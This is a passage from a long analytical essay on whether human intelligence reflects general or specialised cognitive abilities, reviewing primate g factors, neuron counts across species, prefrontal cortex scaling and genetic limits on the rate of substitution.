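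Counts of published reports are a doubtful measure of intelligence. Ludwig Huber objects that some species famous for using tools, such as New Caledonian crows, have shown no clear superiority in experiments over relatives that don't use them, such as carrion crows. Shuker and colleagues describe how counting could produce G where none exists. If observers spend 100 hours with a group of 10 monkeys and 100 hours with a group of 40, they will see about four times as much tool use, deception and innovation in the larger group, even if the individual monkeys behave identically. The researchers who compiled the counts corrected for how much attention each species had received, but not for how many animals were in view.

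Burkart and colleagues reply that if the counts were only noise, G would not correlate with brain size or self-control. But Shuker and colleagues describe a systematic bias, which can correlate with other things. A better answer is that G from the behaviour reports correlates at 0.48 with the ranking from laboratory experiments, where the size of wild groups should matter much less. Burkart and colleagues also compared the laboratory ranking with separate self-control tests on about a dozen kinds of primate, and found that self-control accounted for about two thirds of the variation. Some primates really do seem to do better than others on many laboratory tasks.

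A general factor is harder to detect when researchers analyse individuals from several species together. *A Modular Mind?* examined how 99 animals from seven primate species performed on 17 tasks, and found no general factor. Burkart and colleagues suspect that individual scores were too noisy and that the species, four of which were great apes, were too similar.

### Whether G is g on a larger scale

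Michael Woodley of Menie and colleagues propose another explanation for such failures. A test that every child passes cannot distinguish between children, so it cannot load on g, however large the gap between children and chimpanzees. Using Herrmann's tests, they compared each test's loading on g with the size of the gap between the two species, then removed the tests on which children varied least, one at a time. The correlation between loadings and gaps rose as they removed tests, and approached 1 when three remained.

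Burkart and colleagues accept this as the solution. The reasoning about easy tests is sound, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only three data points. Three random pairs of numbers would show a correlation above 0.9 about one time in seven.

Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues (2023), in *The ten-million-year explosion*, cite a newer result in which estimates of g and G correlate at 0.918, though again only for tests on which scores vary enough. They conclude that G is simply g scaled up to the level of species. But even a perfect correlation would show only that individuals differ from one another on the same tests as species do, not that the differences have the same causes.

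The same paper estimates G for 68 extinct primates. It finds that the largest increase came after our ancestors split from those of gorillas, about 10 million years ago. This sounds like direct evidence about human evolution, but nobody tested the extinct species. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues calculated their G from braincase volume, using the relationship between G and brain volume in living primates. They then checked the results against the Transfer Index, which measures how well an animal copes when the rules for earning a reward are reversed. For extinct human relatives, an earlier team had calculated this index from braincase volume too:

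$$\text{Transfer Index} = 0.05 \times \text{volume in cm}^3 - 7.2$$

With the average volumes from Tattersall and colleagues, the formula gives 41 for *Homo erectus*, 59 for living humans and 64 for Neanderthals. The volumes and the estimates both come from skull size, so they would agree whatever each species' mind was like, and we can't use them to determine whether general ability grew along with the brain.

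### Different causes, same correlations

Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch make the most basic objection to the review, that a table of positive correlations is not evidence of domain-general intelligence. For example, a single general ability that accounts for a third of the variance in each test could produce the correlations in the table of four chimpanzee tests, but so could several other causes.

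In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that tests can correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of processes. For example, if there are six unrelated processes and each test score is the sum of three of them, tests that share a process will correlate.

| Test | Processes it uses |
|---|---|
| Memory | A, B, C |
| Quantity | A, D, E |
| Tools | B, D, F |
| Mazes | C, E, F |

Any two tests share one process out of three, so every correlation is one third, as before. The first component again accounts for 50% of the variance, although no process contributes to more than two of the four tests.

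Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed a modern theory of this kind, in which many different tests draw on the same attention and control processes. They compare g to socioeconomic status, which summarizes a person's income and education but does not cause them.

The second alternative is mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006. In this theory, abilities start out independent but help one another grow. A better memory helps a child learn words, for example, and words then help the child remember. In a simplified version, each of four abilities ends up at its own starting potential plus 12% of the level that each of the other three reaches. Imagine two children with these potentials:

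| | Potential: memory | Potential: each other ability | Final level: memory | Final level: each other ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First child | 10 | 10 | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Second child | 20 | 10 | 26.2 | 17.3 |

The second child began with an advantage only in memory but ended up ahead in everything. If the four potentials are unrelated and vary equally across a large group of children, the final abilities will correlate with one another at about 0.34, almost the same as in our table.

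Arden and Zietsch favour a third alternative, harmful mutations. Random changes to a complicated system usually make it worse, so a mutation that affects several abilities will tend to damage them all. Individuals with more such mutations would do worse on most tests even if each ability had its own mechanism. Some evidence from humans supports this. People with lower test scores tend to have more stretches of DNA in which the copies from both parents match, which allows harmful recessive variants to take effect. Arslan and colleagues add that cognitive ability correlates with health and height, as we would expect if some of the causes are not specific to thinking.

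Franck Ramus extends the argument to differences between species. Most genes active in the brain affect several brain functions, and most brain functions affect several abilities. Species that diverge genetically are therefore likely to differ in many abilities at once, so G could appear even if minds consisted entirely of modules. This explains why we should expect some positive correlation between abilities, but it doesn't predict its strength.

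### The reply and the tests it proposes

Burkart and colleagues agree that g is probably not a single psychological or biological trait, but they argue that most of the alternatives still involve some domain-general ability. If tests overlap because they all need working memory, for example, then working memory is domain-general. This is a good reply to Kovacs and Conway, whose theory includes such widely used processes, but not to Thomson's more general point, because none of the processes A to F in the example is used in every test.

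They also argue that natural selection can favour g even if g emerges from many processes working together. Arden and Zietsch had objected that selection cannot directly target a statistical factor. Selection can favour animals that perform well overall, but this does not establish which parts of the mind changed to make them perform better.

Correlations alone can't show which explanation is correct, but experiments that change one part of the mind might. Each explanation makes a different prediction about the four chimpanzee tests.

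| Cause of the correlations | Result of an improvement |
|---|---|
| One general ability | Raising it improves all four scores |
| Overlapping processes | Improving process A raises only the memory and quantity scores |
| Mutualism | Improving memory early in life raises all four scores, but improving it in adulthood may raise only one |
| Harmful mutations | Training memory raises only the memory score |

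Burkart and colleagues propose several tests of the general factor, g. Researchers could train animals' working memory and see whether g rises, or teach a solution in one domain and see whether animals apply it in another. They could also check whether g predicts success on very difficult problems and in life outside the laboratory. By 2017, researchers had tried several of these tests on rodents but hardly any on primates.

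In mice, working memory training raised g, largely by improving the ability to ignore distractions. The effect was smaller when the training demanded less attention. This is much better evidence for a domain-general process than any correlation, because the experimenters intervened and performance improved on other tasks. The evidence in people is less clear. Burkart and colleagues cite some positive results, while Arslan and colleagues cite a review that concluded existing studies could not establish that training transfers to abilities very different from those trained.

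Jayden van Horik and Stephen Lea suggest that g in animals could simply reflect how quickly an animal forms associations. Most tasks for animals require learning by trial and error, so a fast learner will do well on all of them without doing anything we would call reasoning. This is a fair objection to calling g "intelligence", but learning speed is itself a domain-general process, and Cantlon and Piantadosi treat it as a sign of information capacity.

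In people, g predicts school results, job performance and survival, but the evidence that it predicts success in wild birds is mixed. In one study of bowerbirds, males with higher g had more mating success, but another study found no relationship. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* reports that in another wild bird, individuals with higher general performance were less successful at raising young. Burkart and colleagues had warned that this could happen, since an animal that invests more in its brain may have less energy for reproduction. But if general intelligence is compatible with both high and low reproductive success, then neither is strong evidence about whether an animal has it.

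### What a general factor allows us to infer

A general factor is useful for prediction. In our example, if a chimpanzee scores one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above average on three of the tests, its expected score on the fourth is 0.6 standard deviations above average. The prediction is reliable because it holds whether the correlations come from one ability, overlapping processes, mutual help or mutations. For the same reason, we can't use its success to identify the mechanism.

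We can infer even less from g about what changed in human evolution. Harmful mutations might explain why some chimpanzees or people do better than others of their own species, but as Arden and Zietsch point out, they could not explain differences between species. Finding g in both chimpanzees and humans therefore doesn't show that humans have more of whatever produces it.

G concerns differences between species, but the three large studies of it covered only nonhuman primates. Even if humans scored far higher on the same scale, their scores would not show whether the difference came from one enlarged capacity or several separate improvements.

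## Brains: enlargement or reorganization

Test scores don't show why humans score higher, so researchers have also compared brain anatomy. If evolution mainly enlarged an existing design, the human brain should match what the trend in other primates predicts for a brain of its size. Particular parts, cells or connections should depart from that trend if evolution mainly reorganized the brain.

### Counting neurons by dissolving brains

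Researchers long compared brains by weight or volume because counting neurons was slow. It meant cutting the tissue into thin slices, counting cells in small areas under a microscope and multiplying to estimate the total. In the early 2000s, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a faster method, which SAPIENS's *How Human Smarts Evolved* describes as a recipe for brain soup.

She hardens the tissue and grinds it in detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei intact. Each neuron has one nucleus, so she can count nuclei instead of whole neurons. She shakes the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, adds a dye that binds to DNA, and counts the glowing nuclei in a few tiny samples. An antibody then marks the nuclei that came from neurons. Suppose a sample of 0.0001 millilitres contains 100 nuclei and there are 50 millilitres of liquid. The tissue then had 50 million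 cells, and if the antibody marks 40% of the nuclei, 20 million of those cells were neurons.

Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, used such counts to describe how brain mass M rises with the number of neurons N:

$$M_{\text{rodent}} \propto N^{1.55} \qquad M_{\text{primate}} \propto N^{1.056}$$

A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another rodent's is about 35 times as heavy, because the neurons also get larger, while the same increase in primates makes the brain only about 11 times as heavy. Brains of similar mass can therefore contain very different numbers of neurons. The capybara, a giant rodent, has a 75-gram brain with 1.6 billion neurons, or about 21 million per gram. A capuchin monkey's brain weighs only 52 grams but has 3.7 billion, or about 71 million per gram.

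By these rules, a rodent brain of human size would have 12 billion neurons and a primate brain of that size would have 93 billion. The human brain has about 86 billion, roughly what we would expect of a very large primate brain. *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size* (2014), an interview by MIRI, a research institute concerned with risks from AI, presents this as Herculano-Houzel's case against popular ideas about an "overdeveloped" human cortex.

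The match is less close for the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception and thought. The primate rule predicts 25 billion cortical neurons for humans, but Herculano-Houzel gives 16 billion. She calls the cortex "slightly below expectations", though her figure is 36% below the prediction. The human figure is uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion.

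These counts are also a problem for Cantlon and Piantadosi, who attribute humans' greater information capacity to a denser cortex. Herculano-Houzel's figures imply about 13,000 neurons per milligram of human cortex, compared with about 18,000 for a typical primate cortex in a brain of that size. Humans have unusually many cortical neurons because they have an unusually large cortex. The capacity theory would fit the evidence better if it relied on neuron count instead of density.

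The anthropologist Robert Barton doubts part of the scaling rules. He told SAPIENS that he was convinced primates pack their neurons more densely than other mammals, but not that they add neurons at a different rate as brains get larger. At the time, Herculano-Houzel had studied about a dozen of the several hundred primate species.

### Elephants and whales

Elephants and whales have much larger brains than humans, which is a problem for explaining intelligence by brain size. Herculano-Houzel argues that the number of neurons in the cortex matters more. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) gives the following counts, all obtained with the dissolving method.

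| Species | Brain mass (grams) | Neurons in the cortex (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,460 | 16.3 |
| Chimpanzee | 449 | 6–7 |
| African elephant | 4,420 | 5.6 |
| Minke whale | 2,684 | 3.2 |
| Baboon | 152 | 2.9 |
| Rhesus monkey | 93 | 1.7 |

The elephant figure comes from a single animal. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that its brain had 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human brain. However, 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The team suggests that elephants need so many there to control the trunk or to process very low-pitched calls.

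This is plausible, but the elephant was not an independent test of the idea that cortical neurons matter most. Herculano-Houzel had previously proposed that the cortex and cerebellum together best predict intelligence. By that measure, the elephant has 256 billion relevant neurons and a human about 85 billion. The cortex-only explanation fits the elephant partly because the researchers adopted it after seeing the elephant's brain.

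Pilot whales, which belong to the dolphin family, could be a worse problem for explaining intelligence by neuron count. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) examined brain tissue from ten pilot whales under the microscope. They estimated an average of 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, almost twice as many as the same method gives for humans. They concluded that the number of neurons does not explain why humans are more intelligent than whales.

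Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues reply that microscope counts for whales are far too high. An earlier team had estimated 12.8 billion cortical neurons in minke whales, four times their own figure. That team examined 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. According to Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, this was too small a sample of a very large and uneven cortex. They propose a formula based on the whale's hoofed relatives:

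$$N_{\text{cortex}} = e^{17.052} \times M_{\text{brain}}^{0.6}$$

The pilot whale brains in Mortensen's study averaged about 3,600 grams. The formula predicts about 3.5 billion cortical neurons for a brain of that mass, less than a tenth of Mortensen's estimate.

A small sample makes an estimate imprecise, but it should produce low estimates as well as high ones. Mortensen's team counted about 198 neurons per animal, and all ten estimates were between 29 and 46 billion. Random error alone could hardly produce those estimates if the true number were 3.5 billion.

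Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues also point out that the two methods roughly agree on how many other cells a minke whale's cortex contains. This is weak evidence about neurons, because the methods could still roughly agree if the antibody had missed all 9.6 billion neurons in dispute. That number is only 7% of the 133 billion cells that the new study classified as non-neuronal. The better argument for the low count is that it fits the trend in hoofed mammals. Still, the count comes from one minke whale, a filter feeder whose lineage split from that of dolphins about 30 million years ago. *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums* reports much higher densities in dolphins, though Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues object that the paper's averages give too little weight to the thick, sparse outer layer of the cortex.

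Even from an undisputed neuron count, we could not infer how much a whale can think. Minke whale neurons have fewer branches and fewer points for receiving signals than giraffe neurons, and they may use much of their energy to keep the brain warm. Researchers also have no good behavioural comparison of whales with apes. A high count would therefore refute the idea that neurons are equally useful in every species, but a defender of neuron counts could still argue that whale neurons do less.

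### Crows and parrots

Crows and their relatives do well on many tests despite having very small brains. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016) partly explains this by showing that parrots and songbirds, a group that includes crows, have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. In the 28 species the researchers dissected, the counts reached 2.17 billion in songbirds and 3.14 billion in parrots (Lewis, 2016, *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons*).

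These numbers help explain how a crow could compete with a monkey, but not with an ape. A chimpanzee has at least 6 billion neurons in its cortex alone. If ravens really match apes on a wide range of tasks, as Pika and colleagues concluded, they do it with far fewer neurons.

Cantlon and Piantadosi say that their theory easily explains the success of crows because crows and primates have similar neural densities. But the density and number of neurons could affect thinking differently. *Bird brains* suggests that dense packing helps neurons communicate and allows faster processing. A small brain would still have less room to store information than a larger brain with the same density. To explain crows' success by information capacity, we would need to know how much of that capacity comes from speed and how much from storage.

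Bird brains are also organized differently, with no layered cortex like that of mammals. *NSF Workshop Report*, a 2025 review of animal intelligence research, describes a forebrain in which neurons form dense clusters, although some sensory areas also have layers and columns. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports that a relay between the forebrain and the cerebellum is enlarged in parrots but not in other birds. So a layered cortex is evidently not necessary for flexible behaviour, but the success of parrots may depend on their circuits as well as their neuron counts.

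### Predicting performance from brain size

For decades, the most popular measure was the encephalization quotient, or EQ, which is an animal's brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for its body size. Humans have the highest EQ, between 7 and 8. But capuchin monkeys have a higher EQ than gorillas, which do better on cognitive tests. Great apes may have low EQs because their bodies are unusually large.

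In 2014, MacLean and colleagues compared self-control in 36 species, including 23 primates and seven birds. In one task, an animal had to reach around a transparent barrier to get food instead of grabbing straight for it. SAPIENS reports that chimpanzees and gorillas were among the best, while squirrel monkeys did far worse despite a similar EQ. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of performance.

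Herculano-Houzel reanalysed the results in 2017 and found that the number of cortical neurons predicted self-control about as well as brain volume did, and accounted better for birds. A Eurasian jay's brain is smaller than a walnut but has about 530 million neurons in the part that corresponds to the cortex. Birds like the jay showed more self-control than some primates with brains five times as large.

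Among primates, brain volume and neuron number rise almost together, so primate scores alone can't show which of the two matters. Comparing primates with birds separates the two measures, but birds' neurons also connect differently. Scores may also reflect experience, because an animal may reach around a barrier sooner if it has met transparent objects before. Self-control is only one ability, so even a perfect predictor of it would not necessarily predict tool use or learning from others. Pika and colleagues mention the broader criticism that the results of such studies depend on which variables researchers include, and that testing many correlations creates further problems.

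The relationship also need not hold within a species. Herculano-Houzel warns against concluding that people with larger brains have more neurons and are therefore more intelligent. In her preliminary work on rats, brain size and neuron number did not vary together.

Breeding experiments provide a more direct test. Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, counted neurons in guppies that researchers had bred for larger or smaller brains. The lines differed by more than 15% in relative brain mass, and the larger brains had correspondingly more neurons. Earlier experiments had found cognitive differences between the same lines. In fish, at least, selection for a larger brain can add neurons and change behaviour within a few generations, although breeding could have altered other traits too.

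### Whether the human prefrontal cortex is unusually large

The best-known candidate for reorganization is the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobe, which people need for planning and self-control. By most measurements, it takes up a larger share of the cortex in humans than in other primates. But this is evidence of reorganization only if the share is larger than expected for a brain of that size.

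Suppose that across primates, prefrontal volume rises with the 1.2 power of total cortical volume, and that a small monkey has 10 cubic centimetres of cortex, 1 of which is prefrontal.

| Whole cortex (cm³) | Expected prefrontal cortex (cm³) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 100 | 16 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 251 | 25% |

A species with the largest cortex would have two and a half times the monkey's share and still be exactly on the trend. The dispute is about whether humans are above such a trend. This matters because, as *Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species* explains, researchers who find a part larger than the trend predicts usually infer that natural selection favoured its function.

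Robert Barton and Chris Venditti concluded in 2013 that human frontal lobes are about as large as we should expect. Mariana Gabi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by counting neurons. They reported in *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) that the prefrontal region has about 8% of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates.

Estimates of the prefrontal cortex's relative size depend on where its boundary is drawn. For convenience, neuron-counting studies of this kind treat all cortex in front of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, as prefrontal. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* reports that, with this boundary, the human prefrontal cortex has 7.6% of the neurons and 10% of the grey matter in the cortex. A century ago, the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann instead drew boundaries based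 on the arrangement of cells. *The prefrontal cortex*, a review, gives his figures as 29% of the cortical surface in humans, 17% in chimpanzees and 11.5% in rhesus monkeys.

In 2018, Chad Donahue and colleagues compared these approaches using brain scans of humans, chimpanzees and macaques. *Quantitative Assessment of Prefrontal Cortex in Humans Relative to Nonhuman Primates* finds that the corpus callosum landmark leaves out a substantial part of the prefrontal cortex, especially in humans. With boundaries based on cell structure and function, the prefrontal share of grey matter in humans was about 1.2 times that in chimpanzees and 1.9 times that in macaques. For white matter, which contains the long connections between neurons, the human share was 1.7 times that of chimpanzees and 2.4 times that of macaques.

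This is a good reason to distrust the 8% figure as a measure of the whole prefrontal cortex, but it does not show that humans are above the trend, because three species are too few to establish a trend. In the invented table, the share also rises from one row to the next without any special change.

The choice of baseline can change whether the prefrontal cortex counts as enlarged, even when researchers agree on its boundary. Suppose a brain of human size should have 100 units of prefrontal cortex and 50 of visual cortex, but humans have 100 and 25. The prefrontal cortex is then normal relative to the whole brain, but twice as large as expected relative to the visual cortex. Jeroen Smaers and colleagues compared prefrontal cortex with visual and motor areas, and found that it grew much more than they did in great apes, and most of all in humans. Barton and Venditti, who found nothing unusual,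 had asked a different question. The change in proportions is real in both cases, and the baseline determines which part we describe as having changed.

How unusual the human prefrontal cortex looks also depends on which species it is compared with. If great apes have more prefrontal cortex than monkeys would at the same brain size, humans can be far above the trend for monkeys but much closer to the trend for apes. *Exceptional Evolutionary Expansion of Prefrontal Cortex* (2017), by Smaers and colleagues, dates the start of the enlargement to the origin of great apes, 15 to 19 million years ago. Chimpanzees inherited that early change too, so it can't by itself explain how humans differ from them.

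A more recent scan study, *Enlargement of the human prefrontal cortex and brain mentalizing network* (2025), compared 21 regions in the same three species as Donahue's team. Frontal regions made up a larger share of the brain in humans, as did parts of the parietal and temporal lobes, including an area people use to think about other minds. Chimpanzees fell between humans and macaques. A steady trend with brain size would produce this order, but a series of separate changes could too.

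An unusually large prefrontal cortex would be a reorganization but not necessarily a specialized adaptation, because the planning, self-control and working memory it supports are useful for many kinds of problems. Selection could have raised a domain-general ability by enlarging one part of the brain more than the rest. A forecaster who equated reorganization with a collection of specialized modules would therefore misread the evidence.

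### Growing together or separately

In 1995, Barbara Finlay and Richard Darlington reported that the size of a mammal's whole brain closely predicts the sizes of most of its parts. This is the main evidence for concerted evolution, the idea that brain parts change size together. Finlay and Darlington attributed the pattern to the timing of development, since cells that keep dividing for longer produce more neurons.

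A single change in developmental timing can enlarge some parts of the brain more than others, so uneven growth is not enough to show that several parts evolved separately. Suppose that in two species, the cells that will form each part of the brain double in number every day. In the first species, the cells for part A stop dividing on day 10 and those for part B on day 14. If development takes one and a half times as long in the second species, they stop on days 15 and 21. Part A gains five doublings and becomes 32 times as large as in the first species, while part B gains seven and becomes 128 times as large.

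In 2000, Robert Barton and Paul Harvey argued for mosaic evolution, noting that different groups of mammals can have brains of the same size but different proportions. Alex DeCasien and James Higham made a similar case in 2019 by relating the relative sizes of 33 brain regions in primates to how each species lives, including its diet and whether it is active by day or night. Selection for better vision, for example, could enlarge visual regions without enlarging those for smell.

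Neuron counts provide evidence for both patterns. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas, 2014) compares 41 species. In the cortex, mass rises with the 1.69 power of neuron number in most mammals but only with the 1.09 power in primates. In the brainstem and nearby regions, primates follow the same rule as most other mammals. So an early change in primates, long before there were apes, affected some parts of the brain and not others, which is mosaic evolution.

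The cortex and cerebellum usually gain neurons together. Mammals have on average about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex. The ratio is about 17 in the minke whale, 37 in the brown bear and 45 in the elephant, but 4.3 in humans. By this measure, humans depart much less from the mammalian pattern than elephants do. However, these counts cover the cortex as a whole, so they would not show a change in which one cortical area lost neurons and another gained them.

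### Connections, cells and slow development

Enlarging a brain can itself force it to reorganize. As the number of neurons grows, connecting each one to distant parts of the brain takes more and longer fibres. The agouti, a large rodent, has eight times as many cortical neurons as a mouse but 77 times as much white matter, where these fibres run. A capuchin monkey has eight times as many cortical neurons as a galago, a small primate, but only 11 times as much white matter. The neuroscientist Jon Kaas thinks primates saved space by keeping most connections local and using only a few cells for long-distance communication.

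Kaas argues that groups of neighbouring neurons could then work on separate tasks. SAPIENS gives his estimates of the number of cortical areas, which are regions that each handle a particular kind of work:

| Animal | Cortical areas |
|---|---|
| Rodents of any size | about 40 |
| Galago | about 100 |
| Marmoset | about 170 |
| Macaque | about 270 |
| Human | about 360 |

If Kaas is right, one general process of enlargement produced many specialized areas, which makes enlargement and reorganization harder to separate as explanations. The number of areas also wouldn't show how many specialized adaptations evolved, because experience may determine much of what an area does, as it does with reading.

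Some changes are too fine to appear in the size of a region. Semendeferi and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial organization of neurons*, compared several areas in humans and apes and found significant differences in the frontal pole, at the front of the brain. They infer that the space for connections between neurons there increased during human evolution. This could help reconcile the neuron counts with the scans, since a region can gain connections and volume without gaining a larger share of the brain's neurons.

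New kinds of cell would be stronger evidence of reorganization, but researchers have found few candidates. Von Economo neurons, which are large and spindle-shaped, seemed to occur only in humans and great apes until anatomists found them in whales and elephants. In 2023, Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues compared one area of the temporal cortex in humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and two kinds of monkey. Humans and the great apes had very similar sets of cell types and differed mostly in how active certain genes were in those cells, including genes that affect connections between neurons. This result fits adjustments to an inherited design better than the addition of a new component.

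Human development is also slower. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* cites experiments on organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. One stage of cell division lasted 17.5 hours in human cells and 12.8 in chimpanzee cells. The article suggests that small changes in the control of growth could have produced a much larger brain by increasing the number of cells that make neurons.

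The human brain continues to develop slowly after birth. In 2012, Daniel Miller and colleagues reported that the insulation of nerve fibres in the cortex is complete at about sexual maturity in chimpanzees but continues past late adolescence in humans. A longer childhood gives experience more time to shape the brain. Some differences between the brain connections of adult humans and apes may therefore reflect upbringing, as some differences in their test scores do.

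### How well each explanation fits

Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that the human prefrontal cortex is large, but argue that its size follows a trend that began in an ancestor shared with other apes. They also argue that a longer period of neuron production adds neurons most easily at the front of the cortex, so selection for more neurons in general enlarged the prefrontal cortex as a side effect. This would explain a larger prefrontal share that fits the ape trend, but a share above that trend would need another cause.

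| Finding | If evolution mainly enlarged the brain | If evolution mainly reorganized it |
|---|---|---|
| Humans have nearly the expected total of neurons | expected | possible, since a total can hide changes within it |
| The prefrontal share rises steadily with brain size | expected from the timing of development | possible, but no separate change is needed |
| The human prefrontal share exceeds the trend for apes, if it does | needs a further cause | expected |
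| Larger primate brains have more cortical areas | expected, if Kaas is right | also expected |
| Humans and apes have similar cell types | expected | possible, if the connections changed |
| Crows and parrots do well with small brains | partly explained by dense neurons | partly explained by different circuits |

Only the disputed prefrontal excess would clearly favour reorganization, and even that would fit with a large general increase in neurons. Enlargement has better evidence, since humans have more than twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees and the two species share their main cell types. But that comparison can't show how many genetic changes produced the extra neurons, or whether the neurons would have been as useful without changes in their connections.

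## Genes: how many changes, and of what kind

Some AI forecasters rely on a popular argument that a few general genetic changes account for most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Its proponents reason that natural selection needs many mutations to build a complex new adaptation, so there was time for only a few such adaptations after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. They add that our ancestors didn't need algebra, so they can't have evolved a specialized adaptation for it.

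### How many changes selection had time to make

Six million years is about 250,000 generations of 24 years. In 1957, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane estimated that natural selection can complete about one substitution every 300 generations. In a substitution, one version of a piece of DNA replaces another throughout a population. Haldane's rate would leave room for roughly 800 of them:

$$\frac{250{,}000}{300} \approx 830$$

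These would have to account for upright walking, new diets and resistance to new diseases as well as for the human mind.

*Substitution load revisited* (Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel, 2025) explains where the figure of 300 generations comes from. For a useful variant to spread, individuals without it must die younger or have fewer offspring than they would with it. Haldane called these losses selective deaths. A variant with a small advantage causes few of them per generation but takes many generations to spread, so the total hardly depends on the size of the advantage. Haldane put the total at 20 to 30 times the size of the population. He also assumed that selection could account for at most 10% of deaths. At 30 times, a population of 10,000 would need 300,000 selective deaths for one substitution. With at most 1,000 per generation, that would take at least 300 generations.

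A substitution costs less if the variant is already common. In the simplest case, where each individual has one copy of each gene, the number of selective deaths per member of the population is

$$D = -\ln p_0$$

where *p*<sub>0</sub> is the share of the population that has the variant at the start. The cost is 9.2 for a new variant that one individual in 10,000 has, but only 2.3 for a variant that 10% already have.

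Selection can also act on many variants at once. Suppose 100 variants each help a little, and half the population has each one. A typical individual has 50 of them, and the half of the population with the most has 54 on average. If the other half dies before reproducing, all 100 variants rise from 50% to 54% in one generation. If the same number of deaths depended on just one variant, that variant would rise from 50% to 100%. The changes add up to 400 percentage points in the first case and 50 in the second, because each death in the first case removes many unhelpful variants together.

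The geneticist John Maynard Smith used a model of this kind, in which the least fit half of the population dies. He assumed that survivors could always have enough offspring to replace the dead. Real selection is also less efficient than in the model, because many deaths are due to luck. But sexual reproduction keeps producing new combinations of genes for selection to act on. Ten genes with two versions each allow 1,024 combinations, and twenty allow more than a million. *Resampling the pool of genotypic possibilities* reports that in sexual populations, useful variants spread equally fast no matter how many genes are under selection.

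Haldane's calculation also compared the average individual with an ideal one that had every useful variant. When many variants are spreading, such an individual is unlikely to exist. Warren Ewens instead compared the average individual with the best one likely to exist. For variants with a 1% advantage in a population of a million, he found that a substitution was possible about every 20 generations.

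| Estimate | Generations per substitution | Substitutions in 250,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Haldane | 300 | about 830 |
| Nei and Felsenstein | 97 | about 2,600 |
| Ewens | about 20 | about 12,500 |

The middle estimate improves on Haldane's less than it seems to. Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein avoided the ideal individual by asking how many offspring a population can spare, but they kept the 10% limit. Their estimate is lower mainly because they used 9.2 deaths per member of the population instead of Haldane's 30. With 30, their formula would give about 315 generations.

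The 10% limit was a guess from sparse data. Matheson and colleagues checked it against an experiment on thale cress, a small weed, with 517 genetic types in eight environments. In every environment, far more than 10% of deaths contributed to adaptation. Thale cress produces many more offspring than apes do, so the result doesn't give a figure for humans, but it is a reason not to treat 10% as a fixed limit.

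Variants that sit close together on a chromosome can also slow one another's spread. Weissman and Barton calculate in *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations* (2012) that this limits adaptive substitutions to at most one per centimorgan, a unit of genetic distance, every 200 generations. The human genome is about 3,500 centimorgans long, so this limit would allow millions of substitutions since the split and hardly constrains human evolution.

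Even 800 substitutions would not support the conclusion that a few general changes produced most of the difference between human and ape minds. Nobody knows how many substitutions a mental adaptation needs, and apes already use tools, remember places and live in complicated groups. Modifying these abilities could take far fewer changes than building a new faculty. The time limit is therefore a better argument against many complex new mechanisms than against many small modifications. Even if the changes were general, there could have been hundreds of them, as Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory allows.

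### Whether chimpanzees lost abilities

People who make the time argument usually treat chimpanzees as a model of the common ancestor. But chimpanzees may have lost abilities that the ancestor had, and losing a complex trait is much easier than gaining one, because many different mutations can break it. If so, some abilities that now look uniquely human could have evolved before the two lineages split, when there was more time.

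A large loss of cognitive ability is unlikely. *Australopithecus afarensis*, which lived on the human side of the split more than three million years ago, had a braincase only slightly larger than a chimpanzee's. If the common ancestor's brain had been much larger, both lines would have had to lose the extra size, and the human line would then have had to regain it. If the lost abilities were older still, gorillas and orangutans would also have had to lose them separately. Small losses are harder to rule out, since they might leave no trace in a skull.

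### Counting the differences

The Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium (2005), in *Initial sequence of the chimpanzee genome and comparison with the human genome*, counted about 35 million single-letter differences between the human and chimpanzee genomes and 5 million places where one has DNA that the other lacks. Where the genomes line up, 1.23% of the letters differ. About 29% of proteins are identical in the two species, and a typical protein differs by two amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. One of these changes occurred in the human lineage and the other in the chimpanzee lineage.

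*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* added long repetitive stretches that earlier methods could not read. Between 12.5 and 27.3% of an ape genome either fails to align with another ape's or doesn't match it one to one. This range covers comparisons among several apes, so it isn't the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The 1.23% counts only letters that can be paired up, so the two figures don't conflict. Much of the unmatched DNA is repeats that change quickly, and some of the mismatch comes from the limits of alignment software.

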